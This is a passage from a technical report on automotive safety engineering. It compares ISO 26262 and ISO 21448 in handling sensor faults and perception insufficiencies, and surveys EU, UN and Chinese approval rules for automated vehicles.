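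This method helps most with the search for unknown hazardous scenarios. It does not measure risk, because a generator designed to produce hazardous scenarios does so far more often than a driver would encounter them. If it produces 200 scenarios in which the car fails, engineers still need to know whether each one occurs once a day or once a century. Situations that neither language model would generate also remain unknown.

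### Whether the simulation is credible

Simulator results are only useful if the simulated car behaves like the real one. Cameras are hard to simulate because the glare on a wet sign, for example, depends on the lens, the windscreen and the surface of the sign. If the simulator leaves out the glare, the software may recognise the sign in every one of a million simulated drives and still miss it on the road. Simple simulations can still reveal planning errors, so the level of detail has to suit the purpose.

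In November 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for qualifying virtual test environments, which is described in Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Assessors examine how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how the company uses it. Its use matters because a simulator that is accurate for braking on dry roads may be useless for snow.

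The document gives carmakers and approval authorities a common method, and the evidence can support an application under the new UN rules for automated driving. But qualifying a simulator does not show that a team has chosen the right scenarios to run. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an automated driving company that contributed to the document, said he hoped it would expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

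### Scenarios that nobody has found

Even a long test on real roads reveals only a few of the rare problems. Suppose a function has a thousand weaknesses, and each causes hazardous behaviour once in ten million hours. Together they cause it once in 10,000 hours, which is the limit in the example. In a test of 30,000 hours, the developers would expect to find about three of the weaknesses. Correcting all three would reduce the risk by only 0.3%.

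If a single weakness caused all the hazardous events, correcting it would remove nearly all the risk. If each event had a different cause, many more causes would probably remain undiscovered. The number of events per hour can be the same in both cases, so developers also have to check whether the same causes recur.

A failure-free test can still put an upper limit on the total risk from unknown scenarios, provided that these scenarios occur as often in the test drives as in ordinary driving. The test cannot identify the scenarios, so ISO 21448 requires a search for triggering conditions as well as statistical evidence. Betschinske and colleagues expect some road testing to remain necessary even if simulation improves, because developers need real data to check whether their list of scenarios is complete.

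### Software updates and changed conditions

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that test driving supports a claim about reliability only if the cars ran the version of the software that the claim covers. For machine-learning components, carrying over evidence from earlier versions is probably infeasible, according to the paper, because nobody can explain what has changed inside the model. A company that updates its recognition software every month would need about 42 cars driving day and night to repeat the full 30,000-hour test each time.

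The company can partly solve this by running the new software on sensor data recorded in the old test and checking whether it would have braked unnecessarily. This works as long as the sensors stay the same. It is less suitable for functions that continuously steer or control speed, because once the new software would have moved the car to a different position, the recording no longer matches what the sensors would have recorded.

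Evidence can also lose value when the surroundings change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a winter of safe driving counts toward a safety claim about summer driving in the same city. In its example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

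Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provided about as much evidence as 120 in summer. Adding them to 200 failure-free summer scenarios raised confidence in the claim from 84% to about 90%. More winter driving would add little, since it does not make the assessor surer that the two seasons are comparable. The calculation uses the most pessimistic case consistent with the assumptions and covers a move to easier conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

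### Monitoring cars in use

After release, collecting enough driving hours is no longer a problem. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year pass 300 million hours in nine months. At the limits in the example, these cars would brake unnecessarily 40,000 times a year, causing about four severe injuries. The manufacturer can then check directly whether the probabilities in its decomposition were right.

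What the manufacturer can learn depends on what the cars record. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a safety function failed but not how. For automatic emergency braking (AEB), such a log would not distinguish unneeded braking from failure to brake for a real obstacle, though one may cause harm far more often than the other. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead analysts to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use it cautiously.

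When a car brakes and no crash follows, it is also hard to tell whether the braking prevented one or was unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other drivers would have reacted. A failure to brake is easier to classify because the record includes whether a collision followed.

### Comparing fleets with human drivers

Crash statistics from automated fleets avoid many of these assumptions because they count real harm. The usual method is to divide crashes by distance driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock discuss an early example, Google's test fleet, which drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal.

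Google's fleet had a rate of about 850 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 190 reported crashes for human drivers. But Google counted every crash, including seven that were too minor for an official report. Without those seven, its rate is about 310. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, and their rate is 382 by one estimate that includes them. The fleet's crash rate therefore appears to be either more than four times the human rate or slightly below it, depending on which crashes are counted.

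The sample was too small to show anything about injuries, since human drivers would have had about one reported injury over the same distance. A separate analysis that Kalra and Paddock cite found that Google's fleet might have fewer crashes that cause only property damage, but it was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

A comparison with human drivers depends on the benchmark as much as on the count. The US death rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, so leaving them out lowers the human rate that an automated vehicle has to beat. A robotaxi that works only in one city also needs to be compared with drivers on the same kinds of streets. Figures from test fleets with an operator at the wheel reflect the operator and the software together, and may hide mistakes that the operator corrected.

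Larger fleets reduce the statistical uncertainty sooner for injuries than for deaths. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 77 reported injuries, enough for a meaningful comparison, but only about one death. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars would need six weeks to drive the distance required to compare death rates, assuming no deaths occurred, and argued that widespread deployment would be the true test. But the public would then be taking part in the test. If the cars receive several software updates along the way, the total distance also combines different versions, and a good average can hide a recent decline in safety.

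## Cases that the two definitions do not sort cleanly

Fleet records can show that a car braked unnecessarily, but the manufacturer still has to find out why and decide which standard covers the cause. This is easy for a broken memory cell or a misread road sign, but harder for a radar that has slowly slipped out of alignment or a camera with ice on its lens.

### Whether an insufficiency is a systematic fault

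ISO 21448 concedes in its introduction that "one could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. The argument for doing so is strong. Like any systematic fault, the camera software's weakness with large blank signs is present in every copy of the product, and the same image always produces the same ghost van.

ISO 26262 covers both worn-out chips and coding errors, even though they need different remedies. So ISO's position that functional insufficiencies need their own measures, which complement those in ISO 26262, does not prove that they differ in kind from the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

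*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives a better argument for performance insufficiencies. It describes how BMW developed its first level 3 system, for motorway traffic jams. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find, as they can with an overflowing variable. But if they require the car to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and place them to within 1 metre, testing will always turn up some violations, which the rest of the car has to tolerate. The methods differ here because the causes differ, since engineers can eliminate a coding error but can only make perception errors rarer.

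This argument fails for insufficiencies of specification, because engineers can fix a missing requirement as completely as a bug. Uber closed one such gap after the Tempe crash by changing its software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere. A missing requirement differs from a bug in how engineers find it, because checking a product against its requirements cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote.

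*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) traces functional insufficiencies to invalid assumptions. It points out that the SOTIF process, unlike ISO 26262, explicitly includes repeated revision of the specification. ISO 26262 does require teams to validate that their safety goals are sufficient, but those goals come from an analysis of malfunctions.

Which definition applies therefore depends on the cause of the problem if it is a limit of the technology, and on how the problem was discovered if it is a gap in the specification.

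### How much "design intent" covers

ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour by comparison with the "design intent", which could mean either the written specification or what the designers were trying to achieve.

In the BMW framework's pothole example, a car that drives into a pothole at full speed has malfunctioned if the item definition requires it to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces. If the definition doesn't mention road surfaces, nobody assesses this behaviour as a malfunction, and no safety mechanism follows from the analysis, even though the car and the road can be identical in both cases. On the broader reading of "design intent", the car malfunctions either way, because its designers surely meant it to drive safely.

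The broader reading would bring almost every insufficiency under ISO 26262, since no designer intends a car to miss pedestrians. ISO 21448 supports a narrower reading by describing intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, allowing for "capability limitations due to inherent characteristics of the components and technology used". Under the narrower reading, a camera that cannot see through fog is behaving as intended. This works less well for undiscovered weaknesses, because developers can hardly consider a confusion between signs and vans nominal before they know about it.

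The overlap is clearest when engineers derive requirements for individual parts. Suppose a team requires the car to slow down for potholes but forgets to require the camera to detect potholes full of water. The car then fails to meet its requirement even though the camera meets all of its own. Under ISO 26262, the omission is a systematic fault, because someone made a mistake in the design. Under ISO 21448, it is an insufficiency of specification, a category that includes gaps in derived requirements. Because both descriptions are correct, two teams might both analyse the problem, or each might leave it to the other.

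### Three questions for sorting a case

Three questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

1. Did the part depart from its specification? If so, it has a fault, and ISO 26262 applies.
2. Was the specification adequate for the situation? If not, there is an insufficiency of specification, and ISO 21448 applies.
3. Did an outside condition activate a limit of the technology? If so, there is a performance insufficiency, and ISO 21448 applies.

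The question about outside conditions comes last because those conditions can also activate faults. For example, the overflowing variable is a coding fault, even though it does no harm until the radar measures 264 metres, which depends on the road ahead. Engineers should ask all three questions even if they find a fault, because some cases have more than one cause.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also sorts problems by root cause. It divides camera, lidar and radar faults into hardware, calibration, software, environmental and "synergistic" faults (combinations of the others). It assigns the first three mainly to ISO 26262, environmental faults to ISO 21448, and synergistic faults to the area where the two standards meet. It uses "fault" more broadly than ISO does, to include rain and glare, which a SOTIF analysis would treat as triggering conditions.

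The table applies the three questions to six hard cases.

| Case | ISO 26262 applies if | ISO 21448 applies if |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor loses its calibration with age | It drifts beyond its specified tolerance | The tolerance is too wide, or nobody specified one |
| Ice covers a lens | The lens heater has failed | The heater works as specified but cannot keep up, or the car has none |
| A cracked lens lets in moisture | The crack is the cause | Moisture would also have blinded an intact camera |
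| Electromagnetic interference | It disturbs electronics that should withstand it | The sensor works as specified but mistakes an outside signal for an object |
| A badly chosen threshold | The program contains a different number from the specification | The specified number is wrong |
| Confusing controls | A broken display misleads the driver | The display works as designed and still misleads the driver |

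Whether a miscalibrated sensor has a fault depends on the specified tolerance. A radar that has turned by one degree misplaces a car 100 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres sideways, roughly half the width of a lane. The radar has a fault if the specification allows half a degree, but if it allows two degrees, the radar conforms and the specification is too loose. According to the taxonomy, miscalibration due to ageing may fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis, and gradual drift is hard to notice because each sensor still appears healthy. The car can detect the drift by comparing its sensors with each other.

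When ice blocks a camera, the camera itself still works, and the car must respond the same way whatever caused the ice to form. ISO uses a sensor blocked by ice as an example of when a driver has to take over. The cause matters later, in the workshop, because replacing the heater solves the problem only if it was broken.

The cracked lens is one of the taxonomy's synergistic faults. The crack might do little harm in dry weather, and an intact lens would have kept the moisture out. Together, the crack and the moisture scatter light in changing patterns that can resemble normal variation in the scene, so a monitor designed for single faults may miss them. Safety analysts can also miss the combination if one team studies cracks in dry conditions and another studies condensation on intact lenses. Such combinations in the taxonomy come from pairing single faults, so it does not show how often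 they occur on the road.

Electromagnetic interference can disturb a car's electronics, for example by flipping a bit in the memory of the automatic emergency braking (AEB) computer. It can also enter through the radar's antenna as a signal from another car's radar, and the receiver may mistake that signal for an obstacle. Nothing has broken in the second case, but ISO 26262 may still apply because the software that radars use to suppress such signals can contain a bug.

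Suppose a detector discards objects that score below a confidence threshold of 0.5, and therefore misses a half-hidden car. If the specification required 0.2 and a programmer typed 0.5, this is a coding fault. If it required 0.5, the software works as specified, but the specification is insufficient. Engineers can correct either mistake by changing one number. But if the detector misses too many real cars or produces too many false detections at every threshold, it has a performance insufficiency.

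### Causes that ISO assigns to both standards

ISO lists the causes of hazardous events in the introduction to ISO 21448 and maps each to the standards that cover it.

| Cause | ISO 21448 | ISO 26262 | Other standards or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in E/E systems | – | Yes | – |
| Functional insufficiencies | Yes | – | – |
| Insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | Yes | – | – |
| Poor interface design | Yes | – | European Statement of Principles on human-machine interface |
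| The technology itself, such as a lidar beam that damages eyes | – | – | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Yes | Yes | – |
| Attacks on security weaknesses | – | – | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, and external systems | Yes | Yes | ISO 20077, IEC 61508 |
| The vehicle's surroundings, such as weather, other road users and electromagnetic interference | Yes | Yes | Several, including ISO 11452 |

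All three causes that ISO assigns to both standards come from outside the system, probably because an outside event can make either a fault or an insufficiency dangerous. For example, a driver may be asleep when the steering motor fails, which engineers have to consider under ISO 26262, or when the camera loses the lane markings, which they have to consider under ISO 21448.

ISO assigns no cause inside the system to both standards. The water-filled pothole and the cracked lens show that internal causes can overlap too.

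### Separate standards or a shared analysis

The main argument for keeping the standards separate is that engineers need to know which kind of problem they have. Fu and colleagues criticise an earlier study of disengagements and accidents for not clearly separating faults from insufficiencies. Making that separation in their own data allowed them to find that insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. They add that faults are much better understood than insufficiencies, which the car has to handle while driving because engineers address them less systematically during design.

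The BMW framework illustrates how well the separation can work up to level 2. Suppose a lane-keeping system could steer too hard for any driver to correct. Engineers can limit the steering force with a simple mechanism developed to ASIL D under ISO 26262. The car may still drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can usually correct that. Engineers can then set a target for the drift under ISO 21448, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, and test it on the road.

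At level 3, the car cannot rely on an attentive driver, so the perception system must meet strict requirements for both faults and performance. BMW's engineers found that much of the development work at this level was the same under both standards. They warn that separate frameworks lead to duplicate work and sometimes to gaps in responsibility. They note that other industries treat a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety.

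Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the focus on failed parts. In the *STPA Handbook*, she presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that assumes accidents can also result from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. ISO gives the example of a parking brake that comes on while the car is driving itself.

STPA has four steps:

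1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might do this.

In the AEB car, one unsafe command is to brake hard when the road ahead is clear and a truck is close behind. Possible causes include a defective memory cell, a misread sign and a badly chosen threshold. The driver is also a controller, so the analysis can include a driver switching on a highway function in a city.

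In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) applied STPA to fully automated vehicles and identified 24 kinds of accident, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. They argue that the usual methods, such as fault trees, are based on reliability theory and are inadequate for hazards that arise from interactions, software or human error. They use STPA to support the HARA, so adopting it doesn't require abandoning ISO 26262. The bibliography of ISO 21448 includes both their paper and the handbook.

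Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* states that flawed requirements cause most software-related accidents and that software can be reliable and correct but still unsafe. If so, the boundary between the two standards is least clear for the most common cause of these accidents, because a flawed requirement can count as either a systematic fault or an insufficiency. STPA does not assign probabilities to the scenarios it produces, so engineers still need failure rates for the hardware and test results for the camera.

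Another option is to keep both standards but decide later which one applies. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte and colleagues propose that teams first assess hazards and set safety goals in terms of the vehicle's behaviour. A goal might be to prevent collisions with pedestrians, whether caused by an electronic failure, a weak sensor, an error by an AI component or a gap in the specification. The teams then use the methods of each standard to look for causes.

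Nolte and colleagues illustrate this only with a hypothetical case, but BMW used a similar approach for a car that regulators approved. Its engineers assessed false braking once, whether the cause was a programming error, a flipped bit, a misclassification or an inaccurate estimate of an object's position. For level 3 and above, this order seems the most practical, because people in the car behind face the same danger whatever caused the braking.

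### Whether the definition of safety is too narrow

Koopman and Widen object that the existing definitions leave out some kinds of harm, even when engineers sort the causes correctly. Their main example is a robotaxi that stops in its lane because it cannot determine how to proceed. Stopping may prevent a crash but can block a fire engine. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the number to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured someone, but delays increase the risk to people who need help.

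The three questions do not settle the robotaxi case. The car may have no fault, and stopping may be what its designers specified. The designers could call the specification inadequate only if they accepted that blocking a fire engine is a safety problem, which a team that considers only collisions would probably miss.

Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which a limit on total risk is only one. They give the example of a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, then 50 would die afterwards, 40 of them pedestrians. Many people would find this unacceptable even though total risk had fallen. Koopman and Widen also replace "harm" with "loss", which includes damage to property and the environment, injury to animals and negative effects on society.

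Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, agree that safety involves more than physical injury but doubt that the new term "loss" is needed. They argue that existing definitions of risk already allow a broader view. For example, the risk management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In their view, "loss" mainly moves the complexity elsewhere, because it describes the effects of harm instead of the harm itself. They prefer to broaden "harm" to include violations of people's values, such as mobility and compliance with the law.

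Koopman and Widen anticipated the suggestion to reinterpret the existing terms, and argue that companies mainly concerned with compliance will choose the cheapest interpretation, so a standard should state explicitly what it covers. This is a good reason to change the standards' text, whichever term they use. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define harm only in terms of people's health, and a company can follow that definition without considering the broader one in ISO 31000.

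### What depends on the classification

The classification determines how engineers analyse a problem and what evidence they need. If they treat an ageing radar as a hardware fault, they estimate how often radars drift beyond the tolerance and what share of these cases the car detects. If they treat it as an insufficiency, they test how much detection worsens at each angle within the tolerance, and in which scenarios the car then brakes wrongly. A company could be tempted to choose whichever analysis is cheaper. When the classification is unclear, it is safer to record the problem under both standards and assign one person to follow it up.

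Classification also affects who has to fix the problem. If a carmaker orders a detector with a threshold of 0.2 and the supplier delivers one with 0.5, the supplier has to correct it. If the carmaker ordered 0.5, the supplier has met the requirement and the carmaker has to change the requirement. If no threshold works, both may have met their obligations, and the carmaker has to find a better detector, add another sensor or restrict the function. A contract that doesn't specify how accurate a radar must be after ten years leaves it unclear who is responsible when the radar drifts.

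US recalls depend less on these distinctions. The recalls described earlier covered a coding fault in Tesla's software, cars programmed to roll through stop signs, and Autopilot's weak checks on drivers.

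## Applying both standards to one vehicle, and what regulators require

A carmaker can start work before settling every borderline case, because one project can cover both kinds of cause. One example is a car with a level 2 highway assistant that steers, accelerates and brakes at up to 130 km/h. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, and a cabin camera checks that they keep watching the road.

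### One project with two searches for causes

ISO considers a vehicle acceptably safe only if neither failures nor insufficiencies pose an unreasonable risk, so a project has to combine the evidence gathered under both standards.

| Step | Shared work | For ISO 26262 | For ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | One description of what the assistant does, where, and with which parts | Use it as the item definition | Use it as the specification under clause 5 |
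| List the hazards | One list of dangerous vehicle behaviours, such as leaving the lane or braking without need | Rate each hazardous event and set safety goals | Set acceptance criteria unless a hazard is harmless or generally controllable |
| Search for causes | Regular exchange of findings | Look for hardware and software faults | Look for insufficiencies, triggering conditions and misuse |
| Test | The same cars, tracks and simulators | Inject faults and check the safety mechanisms | Run difficult scenarios and long road tests |
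| Decide on release | One decision about the whole car | Present the evidence on faults | Present the recommendation for SOTIF release |

The shared description keeps both teams working from the same assumptions about the vehicle. Suppose the functional safety team assumes a top speed of 110 km/h and the SOTIF team assumes 130. At 6 m/s², the car needs 78 metres to stop from the lower speed and 109 from the higher one, so only the functional safety team would consider a sensor range of 100 metres sufficient. The standards also use some terms differently, which can cause confusion. ISO warns that a "functional modification" in ISO 21448 corresponds to a "change" in ISO 26262, not a "modification".

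The ISO 26262 and SOTIF teams can share the hazard list, as BMW's engineers did for false braking, along with the evidence on severity and controllability. They then search for causes separately, because a list of chip failures does not help anyone identify low sun on a wet road as a cause.

The release decision has to consider both sets of results together. In the earlier examples, ASIL D allowed random hardware faults to cause unneeded braking at most once in 100 million hours, while the SOTIF limit allowed it once in 10,000 hours. If a car only just met both limits, almost all of its unneeded braking would come from functional insufficiencies. Managers who saw only the hardware figure would greatly underestimate how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

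### Where one analysis affects the other

Driver monitoring is a SOTIF measure, but the cabin camera can break like any other electronic part. If it freezes on an image of an attentive driver, the car keeps steering as before and the driver can read a phone without getting a warning. Engineers therefore have to include the monitoring in the HARA, where it may receive an ASIL.

The rating is awkward because ISO 26262 lets analysts assume that other independent systems work correctly. A frozen cabin camera can cause harm only when the steering also makes an error, but the steering sometimes does so without any fault. The team therefore has to treat these errors as part of the driving situation, like a wet road.

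In the earlier example, wrong steering, an inattentive driver and a missed lapse coincided three times in a million hours. Without driver monitoring, they would coincide 30 times. Suppose the camera freezes at a rate of 1,000 FIT, or once in a million hours, and the fault goes unnoticed for 200 hours on average. The camera is then frozen for 0.02% of driving time, which raises the fleet's risk by less than 0.2%. A software bug that freezes the camera in every car would raise that risk tenfold, so the main benefit of an ASIL here would probably be the stricter software process.

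Faults can also change the result of the SOTIF analysis. Because the operational design domain (ODD) includes what the sensors can perceive, a fault that weakens a sensor shrinks the domain, even if the road and weather stay the same. If a fault cuts the detection range from 150 to 60 metres, the car can no longer stop in time from 130 km/h. Even with no reaction time, it could stop within 60 metres only from about 97 km/h or less. A safety mechanism can detect the fault, but engineers need the SOTIF analysis to determine how fast the car may still drive.

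Abbaspour and colleagues propose such a requirement for the hands-off system described earlier. If satellite positioning, the camera or the radar delivers no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the system changes how much weight it gives each source. If its confidence then stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, it lowers the maximum speed and alerts the driver to take control.

Another of their requirements is a countermeasure that could itself create a hazard. If the car's estimated position drifts more than 3 metres over 30 seconds, the system must alert the driver and slow the car to 10 km/h or less, which could cause a rear-end collision on a highway. Abbaspour and colleagues present the requirements only as a proof of concept, and a real project would have to run this one through the hazard analysis again.

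The two analyses can also require the same manoeuvre. ISO defines the fallback response as one that follows a failure, a detected insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour, so the same software may have to stop an automated car in all three cases. It has to work with a broken radar and in thick fog, and ideally when both occur together.

This manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, the SOTIF counterpart of a safe state. A safe state can let the driver continue the trip, as when automatic emergency braking (AEB) switches itself off, whereas a minimal risk condition applies when the car cannot complete the trip.

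### Two cameras and the same low sun

Redundancy is the clearest example of why a project needs both analyses. Suppose engineers fit two identical front cameras, each of which fails at random once in a million hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour drive is one in a trillion.

Suppose also that low sun blinds this type of camera once in 1,000 hours. Both cameras face the same way and have the same lens and image sensor, so the sun blinds them together, still once in 1,000 hours. The second camera makes blindness from hardware failure a million times rarer but does not reduce blindness from the sun.

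The hardware calculation is correct, but it covers only failures. ISO 26262 requires engineers to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or the same software bug in both cameras. But glare does not make either camera fail, because each still produces the best image it can in that light.

Replacing one camera with a radar helps because the sun does not affect radar. Leaving aside the radar's own limits, the car now loses sight of the road only if the sun blinds the camera while the radar is broken. How often this happens depends on how soon the car notices a broken radar:

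| How the car finds a radar fault | Average time with an undetected fault | Sun and radar fault coincide |
|---|---|---|
| A workshop checks the radar every 400 hours of driving | 200 hours | Once in 5 million hours |
| The radar tests itself before each one-hour drive | Half an hour | Once in 2 billion hours |

These figures assume that the radar also fails once in a million hours and that the car stops using the assistant after detecting the fault. A self-test is an ordinary ISO 26262 safety mechanism, but here it also limits the danger from glare, because the camera's weakness in low sun becomes a single-point insufficiency while the radar is broken.

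### Checking a claim about hazards rated QM

In their February 2026 paper, Abbaspour and colleagues recommend that teams run the HARA and a SOTIF risk assessment side by side, then trace the causes in a tree and derive requirements for the AI components under ISO/PAS 8800.

They also make a general claim about when a SOTIF hazard has no counterpart in functional safety. They correctly observe that ISO 26262 gives QM at every exposure level when severity and controllability are both class 1 or lower, but then conclude that there is no functional safety hazard if severity *or* controllability is in class 1.

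The ASIL table contradicts this conclusion. Of the 20 combinations with severity or controllability in class 1, six receive an ASIL. At the highest exposure (E4), a potentially fatal event that is simple to control (S3, C1) gets ASIL B, and so does an event with light injuries that is difficult to control (S1, C3).

Even a QM rating would not rule out a counterpart to the hazard, because engineers must identify a hazardous event before they can rate it. The paper's hands-off example appears in both analyses, and it is rated QM in the HARA because Abbaspour and colleagues chose the low exposure class E2.

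The numbers in their requirements also need reconciling. The software that recognises suitable highways must be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy could still mean 1,800 errors in ten hours, well above the limit of one.

Abbaspour and colleagues then suggest comparing the measured risk with a SOTIF target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The rest of the system and the driver would therefore have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 false classifications from leading to an undesired event, and only a joint analysis can show whether they do.

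### European Union

The ISO standards are voluntary, but a carmaker in the EU needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which is in force, sets the conditions for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a defined area, trucks on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves.

The regulation requires safety both with and without faults. It defines functional safety much as ISO does, and uses *operational safety* to mean the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, from disturbances such as fog or sunlight, and from foreseeable misuse or errors. The manufacturer must cover functional and operational safety in a single safety concept, and ensure good communication between the departments responsible for them and for cybersecurity.

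Several of the regulation's provisions concern problems discussed in earlier sections. The manufacturer's analysis must cover "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". The regulation gives low sun glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario, and lists redundancy and diversity as separate design measures. Its list of events includes pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which Uber's software did not properly account for in Tempe. The analysis must also cover intentional tampering, which ISO 21448 excludes.

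Authorities have to simulate faults in individual units and check how the vehicle reacts. They also have to test the vehicle without faults, on a track and in real traffic. In one test, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

Another rule requires a vehicle in urban or rural driving to slow by at least 20 km/h before any collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. The car in the earlier example, which approached parked vehicles at 50 km/h and hit the hidden pedestrian at about 43, would fail.

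The regulation is also more specific than the ISO standards about how much risk is acceptable. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Manufacturers have to show that the risk is no higher overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a low average does not make up for a higher risk in one scenario. A footnote suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets that limit, by test driving alone, would take about 30 million hours without a death.

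The regulation names both ISO documents but does not require manufacturers to comply with either. It requires the people who assess the safety concept to be competent in "ISO 26262-2018" and "ISO/PAS 21448". ISO replaced ISO/PAS 21448 with the full standard in June 2022, two months before the Commission adopted the regulation. The regulation also draws on ISO 26262 for judging how critical a simulation tool is.

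*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since March 24, 2026, amends the earlier rules to add detailed requirements for automated valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h and measures against foreseeable misuse by passengers. It leaves the clause on assessors unchanged.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) covers valet parking in vehicles produced in unlimited series. Before this regulation, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year in the EU. The Commission considered valet parking mature enough to lift this limit for it.

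### United Nations rules

Many countries, including EU members, base vehicle approval on regulations from a United Nations forum in Geneva. UN Regulation 171 covers level 2 driver assistance. It requires a system to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to respond to failures it detects, so it too deals with both misuse and malfunctions. According to the Council of the EU, a change to EU law lets carmakers get approval for vehicles whose assistance systems meet this regulation.

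UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for roads without pedestrians or cyclists. According to the text on Lexploria, the system has to manage all situations, including failures, without endangering anyone. The regulation originally applied only to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h.

On June 24, 2026, the forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The rules come in two texts because countries approve cars differently. A UN Regulation suits countries where an authority approves each vehicle type. A Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, but it takes effect only through national law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous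 Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) identify the Global Technical Regulation as No. 26 and expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

After the forum's vote, in a notice dated July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object to the UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

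Both texts rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in use, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) covers nominal, critical and failure situations, the same three groups as in the EU regulation. The safety case is a natural place for companies to present their ISO 26262 and SOTIF evidence, but the quality of the case then depends heavily on the assessors.

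### China

China released a mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 systems in August 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, and does not cover automated parking, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and test in simulation, on test sites and on roads. They must also design the controls and driver information to prevent misuse and abuse.

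China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that an automated system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. A level 3 car must monitor whether the driver can take over, and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. These requirements apply even when nothing in the car is broken. Neither China Daily article gives specific requirements for electronic faults or mentions ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule was based on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with more detailed provisions. The national rule therefore probably covers failures too.

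The table shows what applied in early December 2026.

| Rule | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | In force |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | In force |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Not in force, objections possible until the end of January 2027 |
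| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems | Adopted, takes effect through national law |
| China's mandatory standard | Level 3 and level 4 systems | Released, takes effect on July 1, 2027 |

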